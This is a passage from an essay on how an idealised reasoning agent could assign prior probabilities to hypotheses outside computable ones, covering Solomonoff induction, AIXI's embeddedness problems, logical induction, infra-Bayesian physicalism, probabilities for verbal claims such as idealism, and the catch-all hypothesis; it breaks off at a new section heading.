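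Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox. For any prior P, let x be the smallest integer whose probability under P is below some astronomically small threshold. That phrase is a short description of x, so a prior that favours simple things ought to give x a probability much higher than the threshold, but by definition P does not. A commenter objected that the phrase doesn't count as a description in Solomonoff's sense, because nobody can compute x from it. Dai replied by asking how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody build a device that finds x.

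Another commenter thought that if such a device turned up, people should widen their notion of "computable" to include whatever it outputs. People could do that because they can already talk about the device, but an agent limited to computable hypotheses would have no way to start widening its own notion. Another suggestion was to study how humans came up with the concept of uncomputability, as a guide to how an AI might. Bensinger had told Kokotajlo that human brains are computable even if some of the things humans think about are not. For example, a mathematician reasons about an uncomputable sequence using a finite number of sentences about it, without ever writing out the sequence itself.

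### Whether computable predictions are good enough

Dai also asked whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent people could build, even without what they would consider correct beliefs. The best argument that it would relies on a bound that holds for every sequence, even one produced by an uncomputable world. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave it 1/4, and so on. *Solomonoff induction* shows that the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors never exceeds that of any one member by more than −log₂ of that member's weight.

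Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable and competes with every one of them, but doesn't necessarily assume that the world is computable. No computable predictor does well on the sequence above, so the agent has low regret relative to them.

The argument is less reassuring for an agent that is supposed to find out what exists. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when the truth is outside the hypothesis space, the bound on losses still holds, but the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

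The agent can even miss a simple rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it. They used M's own predictions to choose the odd bits so that M's probability for the correct even bit never converges to 1. The bound on losses does not help, because it compares M with complete predictors, and the copying rule doesn't predict the odd bits. Many scientific theories also describe only some of what people observe.

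### Probabilities for logical sentences

A single sentence can describe an uncomputable sequence, so a designer might give prior probabilities to sentences instead of programs. Arithmetic can express "each observation is the bit to which M assigns lower probability", so this hypothesis could have a positive prior.

Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 how to assign probabilities to the sentences of first-order logic, which can say that something holds for all objects or for some. Logical truths get probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman's further condition concerns general claims:

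P(φ holds for every n) = limit of P(φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows

An agent whose prior meets this condition can confirm a general law, as it can with the universal prior. If "all ravens are black" has prior probability 0.1, the prior probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the law's posterior approaches 1 as the agent sees more black ravens.

Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther took this further in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013). They used higher-order logic, which can also make claims about properties and functions, and proved that some priors satisfy Gaifman's condition without ruling out any sentence that could be true in a suitable world. One can build such a prior by listing all the sentences and choosing, for each sentence that has one, a world in which it is true and every object has a name. The world chosen for sentence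 i gets a weight proportional to 2^−i, so every sentence with such a world has a positive prior.

No algorithm can carry out this construction, because none can decide which sentences are consistent. The order of the list also has much the same influence as the choice of reference machine, and the list contains only sentences that its vocabulary can express. Dai's arguments also apply to this prior. The recipe for the unlearnable sequence works on any prior P, and the probability P gives the resulting sequence shrinks to zero. So if P gives a positive probability to every sentence that could be true, its language can't describe that sequence.

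An agent with such a prior would also have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this matters for ordinary evidence as well as for mathematics, because a real agent may be unable to work out the likelihoods it needs for an update. It might even have the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe among its hypotheses and still not know what they imply about tomorrow.

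Weakening the prior to make it computable also causes problems, because no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. An agent could start with an inconsistent assignment and correct it as it proves theorems, but according to Demski and Garrabrant, its beliefs would then oscillate wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

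### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, their algorithm assigns every sentence a probability, which serves as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence proves true. Imagined traders buy and sell these shares, each following a strategy that a computer can run quickly. The algorithm meets the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

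Bayesians usually require that nobody can construct a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. Only an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can meet that requirement, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bets that somebody could find with limited computation. Suppose a program prints a long series of true sentences, each of which will take years to prove. If their algorithm kept pricing the sentences at 0.5, a trader could buy them all and profit without limit. The prices therefore have to approach 1 long before the sentences are proved.

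The probability that the algorithm assigns to each sentence converges, and the limiting probabilities are consistent with one another. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, the algorithm gives every string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it, and it gives some strings a probability greater by an arbitrarily large factor. In this sense it covers more worlds than the universal prior, although the probabilities it assigns on any given day are computable. It also handles sentences about its own probabilities. For example, it learns to assign a probability close to 0.5 to sentences of the form "this sentence's probability today is below 0.5".

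These guarantees imply little about the prices on any particular day, which may be poor for a long time before they become good. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything interesting. Some of its guarantees depend on feedback. Kusum notes that one result shows only that the average difference between prices and outcomes keeps returning close to zero, while a guarantee that it stays there requires the algorithm to learn the outcomes in time. The sentences all come from one formal language, so somebody must formalise "the world is made of mind" before the traders can bet on it.

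### The Cartesian assumption and the falling anvil

The priors described so far are for an agent that receives evidence from a world, and they can ignore the fact that the agent is part of that world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI sends actions to its environment and gets observations and rewards back. The environment can give it low rewards, but can't damage it or change the rule it uses to choose actions.

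Bensinger's example was an anvil that falls on the computer running the agent. A person can see that the agent would stop thinking. But AIXI's hypotheses, like Alice's about Everett, concern only the signals it will receive, and none of them includes its own computation. The agent also can't learn about the danger from experience, because it wouldn't survive to draw the conclusion.

A commenter called V_V replied that a Cartesian agent could represent its destruction as a state of the world in which its future rewards are permanently low. Bensinger agreed that this might work for the anvil, but thought an agent also needed to understand everything else about the physical conditions of its computations. V_V expected a clever agent to learn this too, since people begin as intuitive dualists and still come to accept that drugs and brain injuries change how they think. AIXI can't represent itself,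 because it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable, but V_V thought computable versions of it easily could.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to bring the agent into its own model. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole history, so the same programs have to explain both the agent's actions and its observations. They tested it on about the simplest possible environment, where the agent sends a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. In joint AIXI's history, the odd bits are actions and each even bit is a reward that copies the action before it, as in the example from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. For at least one sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards so far shrinks to zero.

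Rescaling M's probabilities fixes part of the failure. The probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. If the agent divides both by their sum, it learns every deterministic environment, including this one. Whether this also works when the environment involves chance is an open problem. The failure may be rare, since Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

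### Predictors that belong to their own hypothesis space

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a more thorough repair that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below one half, the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, which is possible because the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

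With such an oracle, the mixture of all hypotheses is itself one of the hypotheses. The predictor can then also learn a world that uses the oracle to output whichever bit the predictor makes less probable. Dominance limits how often, on average, the predictor can favour the wrong bit, so it must eventually give both bits a probability of one half, and the world's output then depends on the oracle's random answer. There are still worlds the predictor cannot learn. If the world always output 0 when the two bits were equally probable, the predictor's probability for the sequence would halve at every step as before.

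Kusum uses this arrangement to show that the predictor can learn a theory that covers only part of what happens. The theory gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is 1, after every possible history. When it has nothing to say, the limits are 0 and 1. Kusum then constructs a comparison hypothesis that repeats the predictor's own forecast whenever it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. The comparison hypothesis is in the hypothesis space, because the oracle makes the predictor's forecasts available to other hypotheses. The predictor therefore dominates it and can't fall far behind. If dₜ is how far the forecast at step t lies outside the limits, then in every world that obeys the theory

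expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ ½ · (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. The forecasts therefore come to obey the theory almost surely, even if an uncomputable process decides everything the theory leaves open.

In the ring world, such a theory might include the rule that the brightness moves only to a neighbouring cell, but no rule for which one. If an uncomputable process picks the direction, every complete and correct account of the ring is outside the universal prior's hypothesis space. The predictor with the oracle would still learn that the brightness moves only between neighbouring cells, which is the part of Particle that describes what the world is like.

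A reflective oracle is uncomputable, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that an algorithm can approximate one with answers that eventually become correct. They consider this better than anything known for ordinary AIXI, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar objection to AIXI, which explains rationality using an agent much larger than its environment. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, and a model of everything would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant don't mind that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can be useful without being practical.

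### Bridge hypotheses

Even with a complete physics, an agent can't predict what it will see without a bridge hypothesis, a rule that maps physical states to its observations. If the agent's only sensor is a light detector in one cell of the ring, the rule might be "I observe a 1 when the particle is in cell three", and specifying one of eight cells takes three bits. In the real world, the rule has to pick out a particular camera and translate quantum fields into pixel values. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think such a rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

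The universal prior can handle a long bridge, at least in principle, because a bridge of a thousand bits adds only about a thousand bits of predictive error. Kosoy and Appel reply that the penalty is often larger for practical learners. An agent that must guess an n-digit password, and is rewarded only when it is right, needs time that grows exponentially with n.

Kosoy and Appel are more worried about which hypotheses become simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of the agent's observations, so the hypothesis that physics changes whenever this happens is also simple. Described in terms of particles, the same event is extremely complicated, and no physicist would take the hypothesis seriously. They add that a Cartesian agent treats its own existence as given, so it can't count evolution's explanation of how thinking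 creatures came about as evidence for the theory.

Bensinger proposed separating what the agent knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and the bridge between them. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure this is the right structure, and remark that it isn't how they imagine babies learn.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel try to replace the bridge with a search in which the agent looks for itself in each universe it considers. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent evaluates each plan by its worst expected result across the set. For example, a hypothesis might fix every even bit at 1 and leave the odd bits unconstrained. A bet that pays 1 if the next even bit is 1 is worth 1,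 and the same bet on an odd bit is worth 0. If the true distribution is in the set, a plan's expected result is at least as good as this worst case.

Treating the odd bits as coin flips, which amounts to averaging over the set, can fail if those bits follow a pattern that the agent's prior doesn't cover. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that this mismatch can distort the agent's updates so badly that it also fails to learn the even bits. The worst-case rule avoids this, although it can make the agent very cautious about anything its hypotheses leave open.

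In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis has its own set Φ of possible physical states. One hypothesis may describe particles, another fields, and another monads, if someone formalises them. The hypothesis also covers a set Γ of possible accounts of what every program outputs, because the agent can't compute all those outputs itself. It then connects the two sets so that, for example, if a computer in the physical world runs a program, the number on its screen should match the program's output.

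The agent can use these connections to work out which programs a universe runs. Suppose it is uncertain whether some program outputs 0 or 1. It compares the part of its hypothesis in which the output is 0 with the part in which the output is 1 and looks for physical differences. If the universe would look entirely different in the two cases, it runs the program, but if it would look the same, the agent has no reason to think that it does.

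To find itself in a hypothesized universe, the agent checks whether that universe depends on the output of the agent's own source code. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as the input and a decision to raise the left or the right hand as the output. If the universe would look different depending on that output, the hypothesis implies that the agent is there and sees a red room. The agent can then check the hypothesis against what it actually sees, without a separate bridge rule.

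This calculation needs sets of distributions. In the comments under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the method would imply that nearly every program is always running. An agent that already knows that 2 + 2 is 4 can't compare a universe in which the answer is 4 with one in which it is 5.

To combine hypotheses with different ontologies, the agent first works out what each one implies about which programs run and what they output. It then drops the physical states and averages the rest. It can't average a belief about particles directly with a belief about fields, because they concern different sets of states. Dreamer and Particle are arguably one hypothesis under the universal prior, but they can differ here because a mind that imagines the ring may run programs that a moving particle doesn't. Even so, the agent might never be able to tell from its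 observations which account is true.

The theory therefore allows a wide range of views about physics but is much more restrictive about computation. Kosoy says in the comments that it handles differences between ontologies by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. An idealist who denies that minds are computations could supply some set of states, but the agent would keep only what those states implied about programs. Kosoy and Appel don't specify the prior. Kosoy suggests favouring simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff did, and calls finding the "ultimate prior" for general intelligence a big open problem.

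The most disputed part of the theory is the monotonicity principle, which says that an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. The principle holds because any account of the universe might be a coarse version of a finer one in which more programs are running, so the agent can never be certain that a given program isn't running. Since the agent judges plans by the worst case, it would gain nothing from preferring that the program not run. Because a finer account is always possible, such an agent could also never be sure of Particle's claim that there is nothing beneath the particle.

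Under the principle, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and the agent can't want a program that amounts to a happy person to run while also wanting to prevent one that amounts to a person in misery. In a review a year after the post, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically odd. She still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The original post works with finite sets and a fixed time limit. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had not yet proved any bounds on the agent's losses.

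## Assigning a probability to a hypothesis stated only in words

Every prior described so far applies to hypotheses already formalised. But idealism, the example Kokotajlo put to Bensinger, usually reaches people as a sentence in ordinary language, and so would most unusual ontologies an agent might hear about. The agent therefore needs a way to assign a probability to a hypothesis stated in words. One shortcut is to imitate the universal prior and halve a claim's probability for every extra bit in the sentence that states it.

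### Sentence length and world complexity

"The witch did it" is sixteen characters long, much shorter than any account of electromagnetism. It is short because the speaker and the listener both know what a witch is. A program can't rely on that knowledge, so it has to specify the witch's mind, her powers and how they affect everything else.

Suppose somebody claims that a witch chooses the bright cell in the ring world. If they don't say how she chooses, the program for this hypothesis has to read three bits at every tick to determine which of the eight cells she picks, just as Flashes does. It also contains code for the witch, so it is longer than Flashes and predicts no better. If they add that she always picks a neighbouring cell, the program predicts as well as Particle but is longer by the length of the witch's code.

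Bensinger worried about a harder version, "the irreducible witch down the street did it", in which the witch is not made of anything simpler. He thought that the obvious complexity penalties might not work for such hypotheses, and that designers who gave an AI a strange formalism for them might set the prior slightly too high. The commenter glomerulus replied that irreducible things are possible inside a simulation. A simulator could, for instance, write the witch directly into the code. The irreducible witch therefore has at least one formalisation, a program containing the laws of physics plus a special rule for one woman. This program has a length like any other, though it may not be what a believer in witches means.

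Short phrases can also pick out extremely complex worlds. One example is "the true theory of the world is the first one whose shortest program has at least a googolplex bits", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros and "first" refers to some fixed list of programs. The universal prior gives this theory a weight of at most 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, because the weight depends on the theory's shortest program. The phrase defines the theory without providing a way to compute it, like Dai's description of the smallest integer with a tiny probability. By contrast, "the true theory is the program that consists of a googolplex zeros" has a modest penalty, since a short program can write out the zeros and run the result.

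Logical words also cause trouble, because they can change a sentence's probability greatly while barely changing its length. If four independent claims each have probability 1/2, joining them with "and" gives a sentence with probability 1/16, while joining them with an inclusive "or" gives a sentence of almost the same length with probability 15/16. With twenty such claims, the "or" sentence is about five times as long, and the chance that it is false is about one in a million.

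The shortcut of giving an n-bit claim a probability of 2^-n also violates the rules of probability. Suppose X and Y are independent claims of ten bits each, so the shortcut gives each a probability of about one in a thousand. "X or Y" should then have a probability of about two in a thousand, since it is true whenever either claim is. But it is about twenty bits long, so the shortcut gives it a probability of about one in a million.

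To correct the mistake, the agent has to treat a statement as it would an ontology, and add up the priors of the worlds in which it is true:

P(S) = sum of w(ν) · P(S is true | ν) over all hypotheses ν

Here w(ν) is the prior of hypothesis ν, for example 2^−K(ν) rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Complexity matters only through these weights, and each ν is a complete account that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. "There are no black swans" is not a complete account, because many hypotheses satisfy it and their predictions may differ on everything except the absence of black swans.

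A condition joined with "and" removes worlds from the sum, and an alternative joined with "or" adds them. Other words make a sentence longer without doing either. For example, "If my sister's landlord's dentist flips a coin, it will land heads" has a probability of about 1/2, and so does the same sentence with "tails".

Length and probability are still connected, but more weakly. If a sentence gives enough information to write a program, as "the bits are the binary digits of π" does, its probability is at least the weight of that program. More complex hypotheses also tend to have lower priors, but *A Proof of Occam's Razor* states this only as an average, or in the limit as complexity grows, so a particular long sentence can be almost certain.

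### Claims with unclear truth conditions

An agent can apply the sum once it can check whether a statement is true in a given world. Sometimes this is easy even when the statement makes no precise predictions. A programmer who thinks "the crash happens somewhere in this function" can't yet predict which inputs will cause a crash. But a colleague who fully understands the bug can say whether she is right, so her hypothesis is true in a definite set of possible programs.

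Even somebody with the complete program of the universe might not know whether to call the statement "the world is made of mind" true. Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, takes idealism to be the thesis that the universe is fundamentally mental, or perhaps that all concrete facts rest on mental facts. "Concrete" leaves out mathematics, which few idealists try to derive from minds. He then shows that many different theories fit this description.

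What he calls anti-realist idealism holds that appearances constitute reality, so for a table to exist is roughly for there to appear to be one. Realist idealists think the physical world exists independently of our observations but has a surprising inner nature. They can disagree about whose minds are fundamental. Micro-idealism attributes experiences to quarks and photons, macro-idealism treats the minds of people and perhaps animals as fundamental, and cosmic idealism does the same for a single mind belonging to the universe or a deity. Leibniz comes close to micro-idealism, and Berkeley looks like a macro-idealist apart from the role he gives God.

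These theories would get very different priors if they were written as programs. One version of anti-realist idealism holds that facts about possible experiences are fundamental and nothing lies behind them. Chalmers objects that such a view cannot explain why the experiences fit together. A table looks one way from one spot, a related way from another, and much the same the next day, and in this theory each of these facts is a separate basic truth. A program for the theory would be an enormous list of such truths. If the list were only 1,000 bits longer than a program for physics, the prior odds would be about 10³⁰¹ to 1 in favor of physics.

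An idealist could shorten the program by letting some hidden structure generate the experiences. But Chalmers points out that we would then have some reason to say that this structure is the physical world. The shorter program is more probable but expresses less of the original idealist claim.

Realist idealism has the opposite problem. If a cosmic mind's mental states have exactly the same structure as the states physics describes, its program may be the program for physics with the variables renamed. This is the same difficulty as with Dreamer and Particle, but here it affects the most plausible versions of the claim.

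Theories with roots in science can be ambiguous too. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that the objective world consists entirely of conscious agents, but Chalmers finds it unclear whether all of these agents are roughly the size of people and animals. If they are, Hoffman's view also fails to explain the order in experience. If some are particles or the cosmos, his view is a different form of idealism.

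### A calculation with the formalisation unknown

One way to handle this is to treat the right formalisation as something else the agent is uncertain about. Let F₁ to Fₙ be candidate formalisations of some words W. Let qᵢ be the chance that Fᵢ captures what the words mean, and pᵢ the probability that Fᵢ is true. Some probability q₀ remains for "none of these", and r is the probability that the claim is true in that case. Then

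P(W) = q₁p₁ + … + qₙpₙ + q₀r

where q₀ to qₙ sum to 1. The formula assumes that what the words mean is independent of what the world is like. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented.

| Reading of "the world is made of mind" | Chance that it captures the words | Probability that it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible experiences, with nothing behind them | 0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
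| Experiences of particles | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| A single cosmic mind | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| None of these | 0.2 | r | 0.2 × r |

The first three readings contribute 0.019 in total. The zero comes from the length of the list that the first reading requires. The 0.02 and 0.05 can't come from program length, because both theories may share a program with physics. Somebody has to set them by judging the philosophical arguments.

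Chalmers thinks micro-idealism gives a simple and unified picture of nature, since all its fundamental properties are of one kind. But it needs some relation between the experiences of different particles to serve as distance, and nobody knows what that would be. He finds cosmic idealism more promising, so the invented probabilities are higher for cosmic idealism than for micro-idealism.

He also considers a compromise in which particles have experiences but space and time are not mental. He says this isn't strictly idealism, though perhaps close enough to be interesting. A designer could add it to the table as a reading with a small but positive probability of being what the words mean.

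The remainder has a large effect on the answer. In the next table, the relative chances of the three named readings stay fixed and the other two numbers vary.

| Chance of "none of these" | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 26.2% |

The agent's probability for idealism rises from about 1% to 26% without the agent changing its opinion of any written theory. The remainder resembles the probability an agent might keep for theories nobody has proposed, except that it concerns what a sentence means. Evidence doesn't help much in revising it, because nobody can say how probable an observation would be under a formalisation that doesn't exist yet.

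A designer could set r to the average probability of the named readings, about 2.4% here, so that the size of the remainder would no longer matter. This assumes that the missing formalisations are about as plausible as the ones already found. They could easily be more plausible, since philosophers revise a view when somebody refutes a version of it, or less so, if people thought of the good versions first.

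Weak readings cause a different distortion. Suppose the designer gives a 5% chance that "the world is made of mind" means only that experiences exist. This reading is almost certainly true, so it adds nearly five percentage points to the sentence's total probability, more than all the serious readings combined. The total is correct for the sentence, but it doesn't measure how likely the universe is to be mental. An agent should therefore keep a separate probability for each reading and use those when it acts. The total is mainly useful for interpreting what people say and answering them.

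In the PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 4.3% accepted idealism about the external world. This figure is a limited independent check on the probability of idealism, because the share of philosophers who accept a view is not the average probability they give it. If every respondent gave idealism a 10% chance, none of them would accept it. Chalmers, who helped run the survey, notes that the question offered idealism, scepticism and non-sceptical realism as rival answers, and so overlooked realist idealism, though he doubts that fixing this would have raised the figure much.

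### The boundary of meaning

"None of these" also covers the possibility that the words mean nothing, in which case neither the claim nor its denial is true. Suppose that half of the 0.2 in the first table is for this possibility and that r is 0.5 for the other half. The claim then has probability 0.069 and its denial 0.831, which sum to 0.9. If the agent then assumes that the words mean something, it divides by 0.9, and the claim's probability rises to about 0.077.

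Kokotajlo's rule for such cases was that whoever introduces a term decides what it means. He added that meaningfulness comes in degrees and gave "aslkdj theory" as an example of a phrase with no meaning.

The formula gives "aslkdj theory" a probability of exactly 1/2, because with no clue to the meaning, every statement is as likely as its denial to be what the speaker had in mind. Although 1/2 could also be a considered opinion, learning from a completely reliable source that "aslkdj theory" was true would change none of the agent's other probabilities. Learning from the same source that idealism was true could change them a lot. If r is 0.1 in the first table, and the readings exclude one another, the probability of a cosmic mind would rise from 5% to about 38%. How much an agent's other beliefs would change on learning that a sentence was true is therefore a reasonable measure of how much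 meaning the sentence has for that agent.

Bensinger's example, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", can be read literally or figuratively. Read literally, it is contradictory, since nothing colourless is green. A contradiction still has meaning, because people understand "square circle" well enough to prove that there are none. Read figuratively, the sentence might say that dull environmental proposals lie dormant and restless, which is probably true of some of them. Chomsky composed it as an example of grammatical nonsense, so by Kokotajlo's rule it had no meaning until somebody else supplied one. Neither reading is about the lowest level of description of the world, so the sentence would not count as an ontology.

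It is harder to assign a probability to the hypothesis that the world is made of partless fundamental ideas. Bensinger compared the suggestion that brains consist of tiny partless mental states to saying that wombats consist of tiny partless wombats. A wombat has organs, fur and a way of life, and a wombat without parts would have none of these. If an idea is likewise a complicated process in a brain, a partless idea would have nothing that makes something an idea. Bensinger concluded that idealism could make sense only in some other way, for example if complex human mental operations had been an ingredient in the laws of physics.

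An idealist would deny that ideas are like wombats. On the views that Chalmers discusses, something is an experience because of how it feels, and a very simple subject might have a very simple feeling. So to decide whether "partless ideas" means anything, a designer has to go beyond grammar and formal logic and take a position on the nature of mind, which is much of what idealists and physicalists disagree about.

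Monads are easier, as Kokotajlo expected. Leibniz held that they don't act on one another and agree only because God set them up to. In the ring world, eight monads could each hold a private record of the particle's movements as seen from one cell. The shortest program would probably work out the movements once and then print eight views of them. Its output would reproduce the agreement between the monads, but it wouldn't show that they are partless or mind-like, or that they never interact.

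"Morality fluid" is the simplest case of the four once Bensinger defines it. He compares his definition to turning the works of Shakespeare into music by a fixed rule that replaces letters with notes. A program for it would contain a description of how human morality works and a rule for turning that description into physics. Nobody else uses the phrase, so the probability that his definition captures its meaning is close to 1. The probability of the sentence is then just the probability of the theory, which is presumably tiny because the program has to describe so much human psychology before it can specify any physics.

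Kokotajlo's rule therefore works best for newly invented terms. It is less helpful for "ideas" and "monads", because the large literatures on them give each word several meanings. Chalmers finds that the labels "subjective" and "objective" idealism are used for at least three different distinctions, and he replaces them with his own. When the people who introduced a term disagree or are dead, an agent has to interpret what they wrote.

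Treating meaningfulness as a matter of degree partly answers Bensinger's objection that someone has to draw the line between meaningful and meaningless claims, because an agent can consider a doubtful claim without first deciding that it is meaningful. But a person or program still has to assign a probability that each formalisation captures what the words mean. Depending on those probabilities, partless ideas could be an important hypothesis or an empty phrase, and a person vetting the agent would find it hard to tell which probabilities were wrong. Bensinger's worry about vetting therefore still applies, but to judgements about meaning rather than to a list of permitted ontologies.

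He also wrote that people should not be rude to idealists or dismiss them in conversation, but that it doesn't follow that programmers should build an AI that can natively consider idealism.

### Algorithmic idealism

Markus Müller, who also looked for a natural universal machine, has developed a mathematical theory that starts from idealism. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) replaces the question of what the world is like with the question of what an agent should expect to experience next. Müller thinks quantum theory already answers the second kind of question, since it gives probabilities for what somebody will observe, while physicists still disagree on what it implies about the world between observations.

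His theory has two postulates. The first is that there is a set of "self states", abstract patterns that one can be at a given moment. For a person, the pattern might be something like the connections in the brain. An agent's self state describes it completely at that moment, without including its location in an outside world. The second postulate is that an agent in state x will next be in some state y, with an objective likelihood that a universal method of induction determines.

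In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, and each new state adds one bit to the end. Solomonoff's universal prior gives the probability of each new bit given the string so far. If the string records a thousand steps between neighbouring cells in the ring, the agent will probably experience another such step. Solomonoff used this prior to predict a world with its own laws, whereas in Müller's theory the prior is the basic law.

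Drawing data from the universal prior is like picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and then letting it produce the data. Short programs have the most weight, so an agent's experiences will in the long run probably look as though they come from an outside world with simple, probabilistic laws. Müller can therefore derive what most idealists have to assume. The experiences can still be complicated, just as a long series of coin tosses has no short description although the process that produces it is simple.

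Chalmers complains that a world of bare experiences has no explanation for its order. Müller's prior provides an explanation, as God's mind did for Berkeley.

The theory also covers cases in which physics doesn't tell an agent what to expect. Some models of the universe predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, chance collections of matter that work like human brains and have false memories. If these far outnumber ordinary brains, an agent might expect to be one of them. Müller replies that both kinds of brain contain the same self state, so there is no fact about which one the agent is. What the agent experiences next depends only on that state, and the state's regularities will probably continue. For the same reason, he expects that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the experiences of the people inside it.

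This translation leaves out much of idealism. Müller himself writes that the theory is "not actually a form of idealism" and that consciousness plays no fundamental role in it. Most self states are patterns that nobody would call an observer, and very few describe anything conscious. Chalmers's definition of idealism requires the fundamental facts to be mental, but here they are facts about strings of bits. Müller also says he is not trying to answer questions such as what the world is really made of. He keeps the idealist's order of explanation, in which the outside world comes second, but drops the claim about what everything consists of.

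Other losses come from the mathematics. Because strings in the bit model only grow, every self state contains a complete record of the agent's past, which is not true of people. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting, but has not yet found one that preserves his theorems. Agents also need not share a single world, though they often do approximately.

An agent that already uses the universal prior would find it hard to test the bit model, because the model gives each history essentially the same probability as the agent does. The agent's observations would therefore hardly ever change the model's probability. Müller thinks the model could still fail, for instance by predicting large fluctuations in the laws of nature that nobody sees. He also mentions private experiments, such as being copied into a simulation or dying, whose results the agent could not share with anyone outside.

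In the earlier calculation, algorithmic idealism would be another candidate for "the world is made of mind". Given what Müller says about the theory, a designer might move 0.05 to it from the 0.2 for "none of these". If r is 0.1, even certainty that the theory is true would raise the probability of the sentence by only 4.5 percentage points. A designer who relied on the theory's name might assign it 0.5 instead, and the agent would treat every success of the theory, which is about bit strings, as strong support for the claim that the world is made of mind.

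## Reserving probability for theories nobody has proposed

In the calculation for idealism, part of the probability went to undiscovered readings of a sentence. Scientists face a similar problem when the true theory may be one nobody has thought of. If a scientist's probabilities for the existing theories sum to 1, she is certain that one of them is true, and she can't assign any probability to a new theory without giving up some of that certainty. Hutter argued that the universal prior needs no reserve for new theories because it covers every computable one, but anyone who can't compute that prior has to work from a short list of theories.

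### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding to a list of hypotheses one more, that none of the others is true. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. It makes any list complete, and a scientist who gives it a positive probability admits that she may have missed something. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) connects it with Cromwell's rule, which allows a prior of 1 only for logical truths and a prior of 0 only for logical falsehoods.

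The difficulty comes when evidence arrives. If the listed theories are H₁ to Hₙ and the catch-all is C, the probability of the evidence E is

P(E) = P(E | H₁) · P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) · P(Hₙ) + P(E | C) · P(C)

To find any theory's posterior, the scientist has to divide by P(E), which depends on P(E | C). P(E | C) is an average over all the theories nobody has proposed, weighted by how probable each is, and nobody can calculate it.

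The ring world shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to Flashes, 0.3 to Particle and 0.1 to the catch-all. It then sees the brightness move one cell clockwise three times in a row. These moves have probability 1/512 under Flashes and 1/8 under Particle. If x is their probability under the catch-all, then

P(E) = 0.6/512 + 0.3/8 + 0.1x ≈ 0.0387 + 0.1x

If x is 0, Particle ends up with a probability of 97%. If x is 1, Particle has only 27% and the catch-all has 72%. The agent can still compare the theories on its list, because x cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Particle is now 32 times as probable as Flashes, whatever x is.

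A catch-all is therefore much less useful than a partial hypothesis such as "the brightness moves only to a neighbouring cell", which rules out some possibilities while leaving others open. Shimony advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability.

### Unconceived alternatives

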